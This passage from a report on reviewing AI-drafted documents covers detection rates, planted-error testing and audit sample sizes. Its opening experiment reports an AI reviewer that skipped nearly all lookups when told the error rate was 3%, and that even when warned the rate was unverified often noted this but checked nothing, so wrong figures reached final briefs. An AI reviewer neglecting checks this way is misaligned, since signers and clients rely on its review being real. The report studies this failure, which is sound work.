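*Counting the Bandages* tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked one-page briefs, each with nine financial figures for three companies. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each uncorrected error as 10 hours.

In the main test, 30% of the drafts contained a planted wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer checked thoroughly, and none of the 40 final briefs contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made about 7 fewer lookups per brief and looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Based on the stated time estimates, this saved 21 minutes of review per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work.

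Warning the AI reviewer to treat the stated 3% error rate as unverified barely helped, and 17.5% of briefs still contained a wrong figure. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified but checked nothing. Wrong figures remained because the reviewer didn't look for evidence against them. Across the three versions of the test, it corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that showed the figure was wrong.

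The reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing, which is not quite what the model predicts. It switched between the two at a stated error rate between 2% and 5%. Checking everything took 27 minutes at the stated times, so the break-even rate was 4.5%. The experiment could not test whether a better drafter leaves as many errors, because nine lookups covered the whole brief and a full check caught every error.

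The experiment tested one model following costs written into its instructions, and people may respond differently. A person told that a tool is 97% accurate might still look up a figure or two out of habit. The experiment is most relevant to organisations that put an AI reviewer between the draft and the signer, because an optimistic sentence in the reviewer's instructions could make it skip most of its checks.

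### Estimates for one reviewer

The next table gives rough detection rates for one reviewer who knows the field. The low estimates are for someone reading without a particular method, and the high ones are for someone with good knowledge or sources and the time to use them.

Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues report the lowest detection rate, in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*. They asked 260 readers, from medical students to professors, to examine the tables and figures of one article that contained 39 discrepancies. On average, readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. Those who spent more time found more.

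| Type of error | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Low: 15% | Share removed from biology preprints before publication, by several people together |
| | Middle: 50% | A guess, for a signer who opens about half the sources |
| | High: 90% | Beginners told to check trial registration found 89% of the faults; that opening every source works as well is a guess |
| Wrong figure | Low: 5% | The 260 readers of a trial report |
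| | Middle: 45% | Auditors found somewhat under half of the planted errors; the same rate for figures alone is a guess |
| | High: 75% | Audit specialists, for errors common in their industry; also a guess for figures alone |
| Wrong reasoning | Low: 15% | Professional teams with a general checklist found 16% of the faults in specifications; treating these as reasoning errors is a guess |
| | Middle: 30% | *BMJ* reviewers found 29% to 33% of major errors |
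| | High: 65% | Two doctors located 60% to 69% of wrong diagnoses and next steps in clinical texts |
| Omission | Low: 20% | Journals' usual reviewers found 20% of the gaps in trial reports, with 2.5 reviewers on average |
| | Middle: 33% | Physicians checking AI-drafted replies caught omissions about as often as other errors |
| | High: 50% | Clinicians told to compare AI summaries with their sources |

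The middle estimate for reasoning has the most support. Besides the journal experiments, *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) collected results from software inspections and found a median detection rate of 30% and a mean of 34%. Individual results ranged from 8.5% to 92.7%, so an organisation's rate could be far from the middle.

Some errors are much easier to catch than others of the same type. Schroter and colleagues found that over 60% of the *BMJ* reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed its biased randomisation, about twice the average rate for major errors. The high estimate for omissions assumes that the reader has no list of what the text should contain, unlike the beginners who checked trial reports with COBPeer.

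If a draft contains one error of each of the four types, one signer at the middle estimates catches an average of 0.50 + 0.45 + 0.30 + 0.33 = 1.6 errors and misses 2.4. The chance of catching all four is 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.30 × 0.33, or about 2%. At the high estimates, the signer still misses 1.2 errors on average and catches all four only 22% of the time.

At the middle estimates, a second signer would raise the chance of a clean document to about 15% if the two signers' misses were unrelated. That is too optimistic, because signers miss some of the same errors. The nurses got about half of the improvement that the formula gives for a second checker, and the students' results imply about 60%. On that basis, a second signature would raise the detection rate for wrong reasoning from 30% to between 40% and 45%, and a third to about 50%. These figures assume that every signer checks the draft,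 which the local lawyers in the Mississippi case did not do.

### Measuring an organisation's own rate

Planting errors in drafts and counting the corrections is the most direct way to measure how much reviewers miss. If reviewers correct a share *d* of *m* planted errors, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(*d*(1 − *d*) ÷ *m*). For a rate near 50%, about 100 planted errors give a margin of 10 percentage points and about 400 give a margin of 5. An organisation that wants separate rates for citations, figures, reasoning and omissions needs that many planted errors of each type.

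The errors used to test reviewers should differ from one another. Showing ten errors to ten reviewers produces 100 results, but if two of the errors are very easy, they affect every reviewer's results. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a test of AI code review with planted defects, made two comparisons that looked statistically significant (p = 0.017 and 0.019) when it treated repeated readings of the same case as independent. Neither was significant when it grouped those readings (p = 0.0625 and 0.109).

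An easy way to make planted errors realistic is to collect real errors that clients, opponents or later reviewers have found and put them into similar documents. However, this leaves out kinds of error that nobody has noticed.

An organisation can also estimate the detection rate without planting errors, by comparing what two independent reviewers find in the same document. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a detection rate of 60% and a total of 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 errors. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors, which is more than most documents get. If the organisation recorded only how many errors each inspector found, not which ones, it can use the method in *Estimating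 the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), though the estimate is likely to be less precise.

This method overestimates the detection rate when reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose the documents in the earlier example with easy and hard errors contain 100 errors. Two reviewers would find 30 each, with about 15 in common. The calculation would then give a detection rate of about 50% and a total of about 60 errors, when the true figures are 30% and 100. The reviewers' findings overlap because both found the easy errors, but the calculation treats that overlap as evidence of a thorough review.

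The third approach is to audit a random sample of finished documents. An auditor who has not seen the first review checks every statement and source, which measures how many errors the signers missed. If the organisation has also kept the AI drafts and audits those, it can calculate the detection rate. For example, if the drafts in the sample had 40 errors and the signed versions still have 24 of them, the signers caught 40%.

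Finding no faults in a small sample does not show that an organisation's documents are clean, though many organisations will conclude that it does. If a fraction *q* of all documents is faulty, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *q*)^*n*. To say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *q*, that chance must be no more than 5%, which requires about 3 ÷ *q* clean documents. It therefore takes about 60 clean documents to show that fewer than 5% are faulty, 300 for fewer than 1% and 3,000 for fewer than 0.1%. If the audit finds one faulty document, the required sample rises to about 4.7 ÷ *q*, or roughly 470 documents for 1%.

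*Counting the Bandages* applies this rule to the decision to stop reviewing. The AI system that drafted its financial briefs made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1%. The break-even rate was 4.5%, so review was not worthwhile on those terms. But the briefs came from only 20 sets of filings, so they count as fewer than 140 independent tests. They also cover only one kind of document and one version of the model, so the count has to start again after a model update or a change of task.

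The auditor will miss some errors too. If the auditor recognises only half of the faulty documents, showing that fewer than 1% are faulty takes about 600 clean audits instead of 300.
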